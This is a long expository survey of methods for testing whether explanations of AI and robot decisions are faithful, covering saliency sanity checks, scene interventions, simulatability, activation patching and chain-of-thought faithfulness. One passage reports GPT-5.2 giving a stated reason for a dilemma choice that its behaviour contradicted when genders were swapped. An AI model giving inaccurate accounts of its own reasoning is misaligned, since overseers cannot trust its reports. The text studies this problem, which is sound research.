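A full deletion test covers the pixels from most to least important and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts with a fully covered picture and uncovers the most important pixels first. The usual measure is the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

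The result depends on what the software puts in place of the missing pixels. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran insertion tests on agents that play four Atari video games and choose their moves by Q-value. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, in 1,000 situations per game. One of their methods makes its maps by covering small squares of the picture in black. For Pac-Man, these were the scores for the Q-value:

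| Saliency map | Test picture covered in black | Test picture covered in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Random values | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same maps did much better than chance in one version of the test and worse than chance in the other. When the researchers made the maps with grey squares instead, the score with random noise rose to 2.98, and the score with black fell to roughly the level of random maps.

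A score of 3.08 is odd. The researchers divided each Q-value by that of the complete picture, so a curve that rose steadily from 0 to 1 would have an area of about 0.5. A much larger area means the network gave some partly covered pictures a higher value than the complete one. It was not trained on such pictures, so its output may have changed because they were unfamiliar rather than because a particular object was missing.

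Tests on a Q-value have to separate the value of the situation from the advantage, which is how much better an action is than that value. Only the advantage affects which action the agent chooses. In the games, the displayed score is a good clue to the value of the situation, and most methods regularly marked it. SARFA, which looks for what is specific to the chosen action, did not mark it in any map that Huber and colleagues inspected. SARFA worked best for the advantage, while the method with coloured squares worked best for the Q-value. An operator who wants to know why the agent chose an action needs a map that passes the test for the advantage.

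A method can also score well because its designers trained it on something close to the test. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) presents VisionMask, a network that draws saliency maps for game-playing agents. Zuo, Wang and colleagues trained it to mark regions that lead the agent to the same action when everything else is hidden. An insertion test checks almost the same thing, so part of VisionMask's lead on that test is expected. In Super Mario Bros., it scored 67.6% on insertion, while the best of five other methods scored 49.0%. On deletion, where lower is better, an older method scored 18.9%, slightly better than VisionMask's 20.4%.

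### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the better known one, researchers replace the network's weights (its learned parameters) with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and generate a new map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a mug, so a map that stays the same can't explain how the original network recognised one.

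In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. If this network's maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relation between images and labels.

To compare two maps, the researchers ranked the pixels by importance and computed the correlation between the rankings. They also used two measures of visual structure. They tested networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with these results:

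- Maps of plain gradients changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM maps, so both methods passed.
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the layers, produced nearly the same maps whatever the weights were.
- Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods to get sharper pictures, also failed.

The sharper maps from Selvaraju and colleagues were of this last type. They helped untrained people tell a stronger classifier from a weaker one, but this did not show that the maps depended on what each network had learned.

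Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. Some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to this output. Someone who sees the outline of a mug highlighted may take it as evidence that the network examined the mug, even though an edge detector would have drawn a similar outline.

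Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. A black pixel has zero brightness, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient, and the image stays visible in the map even when the gradient is random. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the products by absolute size also stayed similar, but their signs were scrambled almost immediately. Whether such a map passes the test therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the signs.

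Later work has applied these checks to other networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) covers detectors, the type of network that scores the mug, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation for a newer kind of image classifier. Huber and colleagues applied weight randomisation to their game-playing agents and found a fault in a method that blurs parts of the picture. Its maps hardly changed when they randomised the output layer, because the method added up the changes in all the Q-values. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended on that layer much more.

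A poor map can pass this test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a method that adds randomness produces maps that change a lot, which improves its score without making it more faithful. A good map can also score poorly, because randomising the upper layers leaves some statistics of the network's activity almost unchanged, and a map with little noise then keeps some of its old form. Huber and colleagues found a case of this with LIME, which divides the picture into fixed patches. The patch borders were the same in every map, so a measure that compares edges gave a high similarity.

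Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the marked pixels are the ones that mattered. This test can therefore rule out a method, but it can't confirm the explanation of a single grasp.

### Changing the cited object in the scene

A researcher can also change the scene itself, rather than cover pixels, so that the camera or game produces a normal picture. At one moment in Super Mario Bros., VisionMask marked a carnivorous plant on top of a pipe as the reason Mario moved left. When Zuo and colleagues removed the plant, the agent jumped to the right. The measure is whether the action changes, although one example can't show how often this would work.

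Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, were among the first to use such changes systematically on game-playing agents. They began by searching 90 papers and found 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

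They therefore suggest a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are marked, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this form:

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** In this game, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a gap. The map marked the gap strongly. When the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the marking became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, so it depended on position and not just on the gap.
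- **The score in Amidar.** The map almost always marked the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results changed by different amounts, often because it died early, yet the marking of the score followed nearly the same course each time.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** To the eye, nearby enemies seemed to be marked more strongly. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and marking was between −0.063 and 0.039, which is practically zero.

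Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. Their results cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. The tunnel map may have marked the right pixels for that one frame, and the mistake was to infer from it that the agent generally aims at tunnels. Similarly, a bright spot on the red ball in NICO's map doesn't establish that NICO confuses balls with the object it should grasp.

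Changing one thing in a real scene often changes others. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" intervention for a change that unintentionally alters something else that matters. Taking away a bowl that leans against a mug also moves the mug and removes a shadow. If the robot then grasps the mug, any of these three changes could be the cause.

In robots, the effects of a change can build up over time. A change that barely alters the arm's next movement can put it in a different position, which changes the camera image and the movements that follow. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) addresses this for vision-language-action models by dividing a successful attempt into phases, and each phase into types of input, such as the camera image or the instruction. Software disturbs different combinations of these blocks, runs the policy again from the resulting states, and measures how much each block contributes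 to finishing the task. This can show, for example, that the camera mattered during the approach, but not which object in the picture mattered.

### Predicting what happens in similar cases

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the robot will do next time. If an arm refuses to grasp a mug "because the cloth covers it", an observer can predict that it will grasp the mug when the cloth is gone. Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness this way and test it on language models that explain their own answers, not on robots.

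In one of their seven datasets, a model reads a patient's details, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Another model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient. It does so once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

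If the predictor is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanation removes every error, and a negative gain means it misleads the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair came from real data in most of the datasets and differed in at most two details. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

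The average includes some highly misleading explanations, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. These made up 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

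The result also depends on which cases count as similar. If they are too close to the original, the explanation adds nothing. If they are too far from it, the predictor needs information that no explanation of the original case would contain. For a robot, moving the cloth by a millimetre would be too small a change, and clearing the whole table would be too large. Unpredictable behaviour also lowers the score. The model Qwen3-32B gave such varied answers that even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%. A noisy camera would lower a robot's score in the same way, even if its explanations were faithful.

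### Is prediction enough?

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This writer had no access to the first model's internal computation, yet its explanations helped almost as much:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
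| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations did in all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But outsiders' explanations achieved roughly 90% of the gain, so most of the explanations' value for prediction could come from a good guess about how any sensible model would decide.

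People who consider prediction sufficient can reply that an operator needs to know whether the arm will take the mug if the cloth is gone, and doesn't need a list of layers. Prediction tests also work on systems whose internal values the manufacturer keeps secret.

An explanation that predicts a robot's behaviour may still misdescribe its computation, because two different computations can behave identically in every case tested. Suppose a robot refuses mugs under cloths because the cloths are dark, but explains that it can't see the handle. If every cloth in the test is dark and covers the handle, the explanation predicts every refusal. If someone then covers the handle with a white cloth, the explanation wrongly predicts a refusal. Saulières describes surrogate models, simple models such as decision trees that are trained to imitate a policy. If only behaviour counted, a tree that copied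 every tested decision would be a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that works quite differently.

Researchers who want more than prediction look for causal mediation, meaning they try to find the internal quantity through which an input affects the output. They usually use activation patching, in which they run a network on two different inputs, copy some internal numbers from one run into the other, and observe how the output changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this method to the vision-language-action models π₀.₅, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

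Suppose an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers copy numbers from a second run with a different instruction, a different layout or both. The arm's reaction depends on what the copied numbers represent:

| Copied information | Other fruit requested, positions swapped | Other fruit requested, same positions | Same fruit requested, positions swapped |
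|---|---|---|---|
| Where each fruit lies | Reaches for the banana | No change | Reaches for the banana |
| Which fruit to pick up | Reaches for the banana | Reaches for the banana | No change |
| Which spot to reach for | No change | Reaches for the banana | Reaches for the banana |

The first column separates the target's identity from its location. With both the request and the positions swapped, the target in the second run is a banana, but it lies on the left, where the apple was. The measure is the share of the way that the arm's path moves towards the path it would take to the other fruit:

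E = ⟨τ_patch − τ₀, τ_ref − τ₀⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖²

Here τ₀ is the original path, τ_patch is the path after copying, and τ_ref is the path to the other fruit. A value of 0 means no shift in that direction, and 1 means a complete shift.

The part of each model that generates movements receives information from many layers. In MolmoBot, copying the information from layer 24 alone gave an average shift of more than 0.5 across the last two columns. In the first column, no layer in any of the three models gave a shift above 0.022. This fits the bottom row, so the movement part seems to receive a location to reach for rather than the name of a fruit. Earlier in the network, copying the numbers for the word "banana" sent the arm to the banana on the right, as in the middle row.

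Evidence from inside the model would therefore support an explanation such as "I reached left because the apple is there." To check the result in complete tasks, the researchers fine-tuned MolmoBot with only one of the 36 connections between the layers and the movement part. The version connected to layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of simulated attempts, close to the original model's 46.9%, while the version connected to layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%.

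Patching is still an indirect test. Copying can create combinations of numbers that the network would never produce on its own, much as covering pixels creates unnatural pictures. The researchers note that a successful transfer doesn't show that the information is stored only in that place. Their experiments cover the first moment of an attempt, with 13 pairs of objects and two positions, and don't include refusals. An internal quantity can also have a different effect from the one expected, as when MIND's features for π₀.₅ changed the movement in the opposite direction to their names.

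How much testing an explanation needs depends on whether it describes the robot's behaviour or a step inside the system. Trying various cloths is enough to test "I will grasp the mug if you lift the cloth". But "I refused because my confidence was too low" describes an internal step, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Testing this explanation in a modular robot is much easier than patching a large network, because engineers can directly change the number that passes from the detector to the rule.

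### Testing one refusal

Suppose the mug robot declines a request and reports, "I did not grasp because the mug was detected with confidence 0.56." An engineer has told the operator that the robot needs a confidence of 0.7 to grasp. The numbers and the test are invented, but the test combines ideas from the experiments above.

The engineer first takes ten pictures of the untouched scene. The confidence stays between 0.54 and 0.58 and the arm never moves, so later changes within this range mean nothing. Three tests follow:

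1. **Change the score and keep the scene.** The engineer replays a stored picture and overwrites the confidence before it reaches the rule, trying 0.60, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.90. The rest of the software runs as usual.
2. **Change the scene and keep the score.** The engineer lifts the cloth off the mug but continues to give the rule a confidence of 0.56. The detector also processes the new picture, and the software records the confidence that it would have passed on.
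3. **Change an object that the explanation doesn't cite.** The engineer puts the cloth back, lets the detector's confidence reach the rule again, and moves the peach to the other end of the table. The peach must not have covered the mug or cast a shadow on it.

| Test | Outcome | What it shows about the rule | What it shows about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the score | The arm moves at 0.71 and 0.90 but not at 0.60 or 0.69 | It uses the confidence, with a threshold of about 0.7 | Nothing, because the engineer set it |
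| Change the score | The arm stays still even at 0.90 | Something else also prevents the grasp, such as a low Q-value | Nothing |
| Keep the score, lift the cloth | The arm stays still, and the recorded confidence rises to 0.83 | The cloth has no visible effect except through the confidence | The cloth had lowered it |
| Keep the score, lift the cloth | The arm stays still, and the recorded confidence remains near 0.56 | The same | The cloth was not the cause |
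| Keep the score, lift the cloth | The arm moves | The decision also depends on the scene in some other way | The recorded value has to be read separately |
| Move the peach | Neither the confidence nor the decision changes | No sign of an influence that the robot left out | The peach had no visible effect |
| Move the peach | The confidence rises to 0.74 and the arm moves | The explanation was right about the rule | The peach had helped to lower it |
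| Move the peach | The confidence remains near 0.56 but the arm moves | The explanation was wrong or incomplete | The peach had no visible effect |

If the arm stays still at 0.90, the robot's sentence may still be true. Two conditions may each be enough to prevent the grasp, for example low confidence and a grasp value below 0.3. The engineer can check this by taking a scene in which the arm did grasp the mug and overwriting the confidence with 0.56. If the arm now stays still, low confidence is enough to stop it. The robot should then have given both reasons, since an operator who fixes only the confidence will get another refusal.

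The second test can miss an effect for the same reason. With the confidence held at 0.56, the rule refuses whatever else changes, so the test would not reveal whether the cloth affects the grasp value. The engineer should repeat the test with the confidence held at 0.90 and compare the arm's decisions with and without the cloth.

An operator can lift the cloth or move the peach without access to the software. If the arm then takes the mug, the operator knows what to do next time, but not whether the robot's reason was right. The cloth could have acted through the confidence or through the grasp value, and only overwriting those numbers can show which. An end-to-end policy with no detector has no such number to overwrite, so an engineer would have to rely on scene changes or use patching to try to find a suitable quantity inside the network.

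## Do reasons stated in words drive the robot's action?

Suppose a robot explains, "I left the mug because the cloth hides its handle." A separate language model may have written this sentence after the policy made its decision, much as ChatGPT put decomposed Q-values into words. The sentence can't have driven the decision in that case, because the policy never receives it, though it may still describe the decision correctly. Other policies write out their reasoning before they move and use the text as an input. The sentence can then influence the action, and an engineer can test whether it does by overwriting the sentence and checking if the action changes. But the policy also receives the camera image, so it might have left the mug whatever the sentence was.

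### Explaining a policy through a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain a policy without looking inside it. They use only the situations it faces and the actions it takes. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, to imitate the policy. The training data include situations that the tree itself gets into, so that it learns to recover from its own errors.
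2. For the action in question, follow the tree from its first question to the action. The answers along this path form a list of facts, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble".
3. Give a language model a description of the task, three sample explanations, the list of facts and the action, and ask it for the reason.

The main test used a simulated search-and-rescue game, not a robot arm. An engineer who clears rubble and a medic who rescues victims move through 20 rooms. The researchers programmed both agents, so they knew the true reasons for the agents' actions. Some agents explored every room first, some cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them, and some followed a fixed route and ignored both.

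The path is useful partly because of what it omits. For example, if an engineer walks away from visible rubble and the path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

A human expert checked the explanations that GPT-4 wrote with the path, with a sample of recorded behaviour instead, and with neither. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. These are some of the results, most of them based on 20 cases each:

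| Strategy and situation | Measure | Path | Recorded behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first, move fits both strategies | Right strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue first, move fits both strategies | Right strategy | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed route | Right strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Explore first, move fits both strategies | Right next action | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Rescue first, goal one step away | Right next action | 40% | 75% | 65% |
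| Fixed route | Right next action | 40% | 65% | 35% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, as a sensible agent would. A language model asked why a robot arm left a mug alone might also assume a sensible motive, such as avoiding a spill.

The path contains only facts relevant to the current action, so it was less helpful for predicting the next action when the agent was about to reach its goal. A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. On the fixed route, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of the next actions from recorded behaviour by noticing that the agent kept moving north and south, but it never identified why the agent did so.

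The path reduced invented content in every category that Zhang and colleagues charted, although they don't give the rates as numbers. Giving GPT-4 recorded behaviour sometimes led to more invented content than giving it no information. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was more cautious without any.

### Could people predict the next move?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly students. The participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations from recorded behaviour, or a plain list of the facts on the path. All three differences were significant, but the figure for each comparison differs between the paper's main text and its appendix, so it is unclear which of the three alternatives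 worked best.

Explanations by a human expert did not lead to significantly different predictions. But this comparison depends on only 16 cases in which one type of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't, which is too few to show that the two types are equally good. Participants preferred the expert's explanations when they compared the two types directly.

Participants had no significant preference between the path-based explanations and those from recorded behaviour, although the ones from recorded behaviour were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some participants said an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but they still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably identify invented facts. An operator's approval is therefore weak evidence that a language model has described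 the policy correctly.

### When the tree disagrees with the policy

The trees' output matched the policy's action in 83 to 100% of cases in the rescue game, 78% in a version of Pac-Man and 75% in a game of finding a red ball. The software explains an action only when the tree and the policy agree, which leaves a quarter of the actions in the ball game unexplained. These may well be the unusual actions that an operator would ask about.

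If a robot refuses 20 of 1,000 requests, a decision tree that always predicts "grasp" would agree with the robot's policy 98% of the time but explain none of the refusals. Engineers would therefore have to measure agreement on refusals separately.

Even when the tree and the policy produce the same action, they may do so for different reasons. The language model cannot detect this, because its instructions present the facts on the tree's path as the ones the agent considered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match with the policy's actual decision process, but they argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

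The method also needs a list of named facts as input and can't work directly from camera images, so it couldn't explain the mug detector's confidence.

### Policies that write before they move

When a vision-language-action model writes out its reasoning before acting, the text can strongly affect the robot's movement. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm instructions that named the wrong object. When they supplied the reasoning the model would have written for the correct instruction, success rose from 11.5% to 59.3%. Success was 97.3% when the instruction was also correct.

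Another test is to stop the reasoning early. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a model output a movement after only the first few reasoning steps and measures how far it is from the movement after the full reasoning. A large distance suggests that the missing steps mattered. The distance was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, so the arm would have moved in much the same way without it. *Fast ECoT* suggests this is likely because the model was built from OpenVLA, which learned to move without writing anything.

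A robot can also fail to carry out a correct written plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arm that planned to pick up soup but grasped cream cheese. The paper calls this mismatch a faithfulness gap. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because the arm's movements did not follow them.

To close the gap, their software generates up to ten candidate movements and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o compares the results with the plan, and the arm carries out the first movement whose result matches. On familiar tasks, the arm succeeded 94 to 97% of the time. With a new camera viewpoint and background, its success rate was only 45%, but this was over 17 percentage points higher than the next best method's.

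This check makes the arm's behaviour match its words, which helps an operator who relies on them, but it doesn't show that the words caused the behaviour. An arm can also fail the check when its plan did cause its choice, for example if it chose the soup because of the plan and then missed.

### When is the text a cause of the action?

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at its action, from functional reasoning, which improves performance but isn't necessarily faithful.

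They tested models that plan a car's path, not robots that grasp. Each model receives a camera image *o* and writes three steps of text: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "turn right" (z₃). It then outputs the path *a* as a series of points. The text is faithful in the strict sense if it is a causal mediator, meaning that the image affects the path only through the text:

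p( a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps ) = E[ p( a | z₃ ) ]

The expression do(z_k = z′) means someone overwrites step *k* with *z′*. *E* is the average over whatever the model writes in the remaining steps. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if it would have gone straight based on the image alone.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict for a grasping arm. "Grasp the mug" doesn't contain the mug's coordinates, so the arm still needs the image to aim. A more realistic requirement is that the text determines which object the arm reaches for, or whether it reaches at all, while the image determines where the hand goes. The results from Trinh and colleagues show partial mediation of this kind. The supplied text improved success on all ten tasks but did not fully restore success. The wrong instruction may still have influenced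 the arm directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted its movements.

### Training for consistency instead

Foutter and colleagues consider the strict definition impractical as a training target because it requires overwriting the model's text. They train for a weaker condition, which is that five pairs have to be consistent:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
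- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

They argue that a model that meets the strict definition will pass all five checks, but point out that a model can also pass without meeting it, for example by computing the path from the image alone and writing text that happens to fit.

The check on the scene description may also reject a faithful explanation. If a robot mistakes a peach for a ball and leaves it alone for that reason, "I left it because it is a ball" is faithful but doesn't match the image.

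The researchers automated the checks by having Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples and training a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce those labels. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human judges in 87 to 95% of clear cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight, was 87%.

They then used Pinocchio's verdicts as part of the reward for training a driving model on about 100,000 scenes. The table shows results for about 20,000 new scenes in Germany. The error is the average distance between the predicted path and a human driver's path:

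| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning that matches expert examples | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The model rewarded for consistency produced the most consistent text, and its path error was about 4% larger than the most accurate model's. But Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments.

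Another version was rewarded for text that made the final path easier to predict. Only 25.0% of its examples were fully consistent, a lower share than for the starting model.

The researchers also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them and its text in 18.2%, but the text correctly accounted for the new path in only 7.6% (about five scenes). The best of the other models reached 4.6% (about three scenes), so the difference could easily be chance. In about 16 of the 21 scenes where the consistency-trained model changed its path appropriately, its text didn't correctly account for the change. We would expect this if the image often affects the path without going through the text.

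All of these tests used recorded or edited scenes, and the predicted paths never steered a car.

### Reasoning about whether to act at all

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) directly studies reasons for doing nothing, but in a language model rather than a robot. Qwen3-8B follows written conversations among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of points in the dataset, for example when someone has stated a wrong fact. The same model can write its reasoning first or answer directly.

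The researchers compared the untrained model with reasoning to a version trained to answer directly. The counts below are worked out from the published error rates for 400 test points:

| | With reasoning | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke when it should have | 16 of 38 | 35 of 38 |
| Spoke when it should have been silent | 84 of 362 | 100 of 362 |
| F1 for speaking | 0.23 | 0.40 |
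| F1 for silence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.536 | 0.620 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two choices, so the rare choice counts as much as the common one. A model that always stayed silent would be right 90.5% of the time here but have a macro-F1 of only 0.475.

Mendi and Bent describe a trade-off between performance and reasoning that people can inspect. The direct model makes better decisions, mainly because it misses far fewer opportunities, but it gives no reasons. The models compared differ in training as well as in reasoning, since only the direct model was trained for the task. Before training, the model did far worse without reasoning (0.096) than with it, because it spoke almost every time. After training, its score fell to 0.367 when it had to reason.

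Training did not bring the reasoning version up to the direct version's score, which is the stronger evidence for a trade-off. Training the reasoning version on its own successful reasoning lowered its score from 0.536 to 0.455 or less. Reinforcement learning gave 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions, and 0.549 with a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. Scores varied too much between repeated runs for either result to count as a change from 0.536.

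One reason could be that the model learned nothing from about 15 of every 16 prompts. This type of reinforcement learning compares eight answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when all eight lead to the same decision, right or wrong. A setup with more varied answers reduced that share to about 3 in 16 but didn't improve the results.

### Did the model give the right reason?

Each opportunity to speak belongs to one of five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. GPT-5 sorted the model's stated reasons into the same types. The stated reason matched the opportunity's labelled type in 37.8% of cases for the untrained model, 42.5% after training for correct decisions, and 47.4% after training with the bonus for decisions that depend on the reasoning.

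These figures are hard to interpret because two human judges who sorted 120 of the explanations chose the same type only 38.3% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, but small differences could still be noise.

A match also shows only that the model identified the right kind of opportunity, not that it spoke for that reason. The version that reached 47.4% had a macro-F1 of 0.500, so its more accurate reasons did not come with better decisions.

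### Three ways to overestimate faithfulness

Mendi and Bent also looked for the decision inside the network using probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. They drew three warnings from these experiments.

Accuracy is misleading here because speaking is rare. A probe that always predicts silence would be right 87% of the time on the full dataset. The researchers therefore used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 however rare speaking is. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. Its score stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 at the end. In the direct model, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model had written anything.

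**A probe placed after the reasoning can pick up the text itself.** In cases where the stated reason differed from the labelled one, a probe at the end of the reasoning matched the stated reason 40.4% of the time and the labelled one 20.2%. By then the network had processed its own explanation, so the probe may have detected the wording rather than a reason the model had already represented. Before the reasoning, the probe matched the stated reason in only 25.8% of cases. The same concern applies to the rise to 0.976, since the last lines of the reasoning may already state the decision.

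**Removing the reasoning also changes how the model works.** Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing all of it with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%, nearly always from silence to speaking. Disturbing the reasoning pushes the model back towards its tendency to speak almost every time, so the 27.7% may overstate how much the second half mattered. The 12.6-percentage-point difference is better evidence that the content matters, because it shows how much the first half of the real reasoning kept decisions as they were.

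### What applies to a robot that seldom refuses?

Refusal, where the robot does nothing, is usually the rare choice, so an engineer who tests a probe should report how many refusals it detects and how many grasps it mistakes for refusals. Rare refusals also make the robot harder to train. If it grasps in all eight attempts at a request it should refuse, the kind of reinforcement learning used here has no refusal to reward.

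The warning about probe position applies to any robot that generates text before it moves, but not to explanations written by a separate language model, because that text never enters the policy's network.

Deleting the reasoning could be an especially misleading test for refusals. If a robot grasps by default when it has no reasoning, deleting "the cloth hides the handle" may turn a refusal into a grasp even if the cloth didn't cause the refusal. A fairer test would also replace the reason, once with neutral text of the same length and once with a different reason for refusing, and compare the results. For a model that learned to move before it learned to write, deletion could instead underestimate the text's influence. The action might change little because the model falls back on a skill that never needed the text, as may have happened in *Fast ECoT*.

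The scores of 0.536 and 0.620 don't apply to robots, because they come from one language model making one type of decision in synthetic conversations. A robot also has to carry out a movement, and a mistaken grasp can do more harm than an unnecessary remark. Only tests on a given robot can show whether reasoning makes it better or worse at refusing.

Such tests need many refusals, because an effect of 12.6 percentage points would change only two or three decisions out of 20. Engineers could stage scenes that call for a refusal, but the results may not hold in ordinary use. A probe that Mendi and Bent trained on short reconstructed situations did little better than chance on full conversations.

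## What do explanations do for the people who work with the robot?

An explanation can change how people see a robot even if it is unrelated to the computation that produced the robot's decisions. In the board-game experiment with two virtual NICO robots, hard-coded reasons made one robot seem more human-like. But people did not rate it as more competent, and they were no more willing to bet on it.

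### Invented reasons in a board game

In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues ran this experiment online. The robots played Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, in which nine small boards make up one large board. The same learning algorithm chose both robots' moves. A set of 12 rules then compared the chosen move with the board and produced a justification, such as that the robot had blocked its opponent from winning a small board. Such a justification can be true of the board without being the reason the algorithm chose the move.

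Each participant watched three clips, with three moves by each robot, and bet on the winner after each clip. The clips were short so that people would find the game hard to judge and pay more attention to what the robots said. In one group the red robot explained its moves, in another the blue robot did, and in a control group both robots only announced theirs. The analysis covers 92 people.

The explaining robots scored about 13% higher on human-likeness (12.42 against 10.97). This difference was significant only after the researchers had pooled the red and blue robots. Explaining robots of either colour also seemed more lifelike than blue robots that gave no reasons, but not significantly more than red ones that gave none. Ratings of intelligence, safety and competence did not differ significantly. The bets were as follows:

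| Group | Bets on blue | Bets on red |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot explains | 36 | 57 |
| Blue explains | 37 | 47 |
| Red explains | 46 | 53 |

In the two groups where one robot gave explanations, that robot received 90 of 183 bets (49%). The red robot was the favourite when neither robot explained, perhaps because of its colour, voice or position. Its share of the bets was slightly lower when it gave reasons.

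Ambsdorf and colleagues measured trust only indirectly, through perceived competence and the bets, and neither showed an effect. They also note that the explaining robot talked more, which could by itself make a robot seem livelier. Useful comparisons would have included a robot that made small talk for the same length of time and one that gave faithful reasons. Without them, the experiment shows that a reason needn't be faithful to affect people's impressions, but not whether a faithful one would have affected them more.

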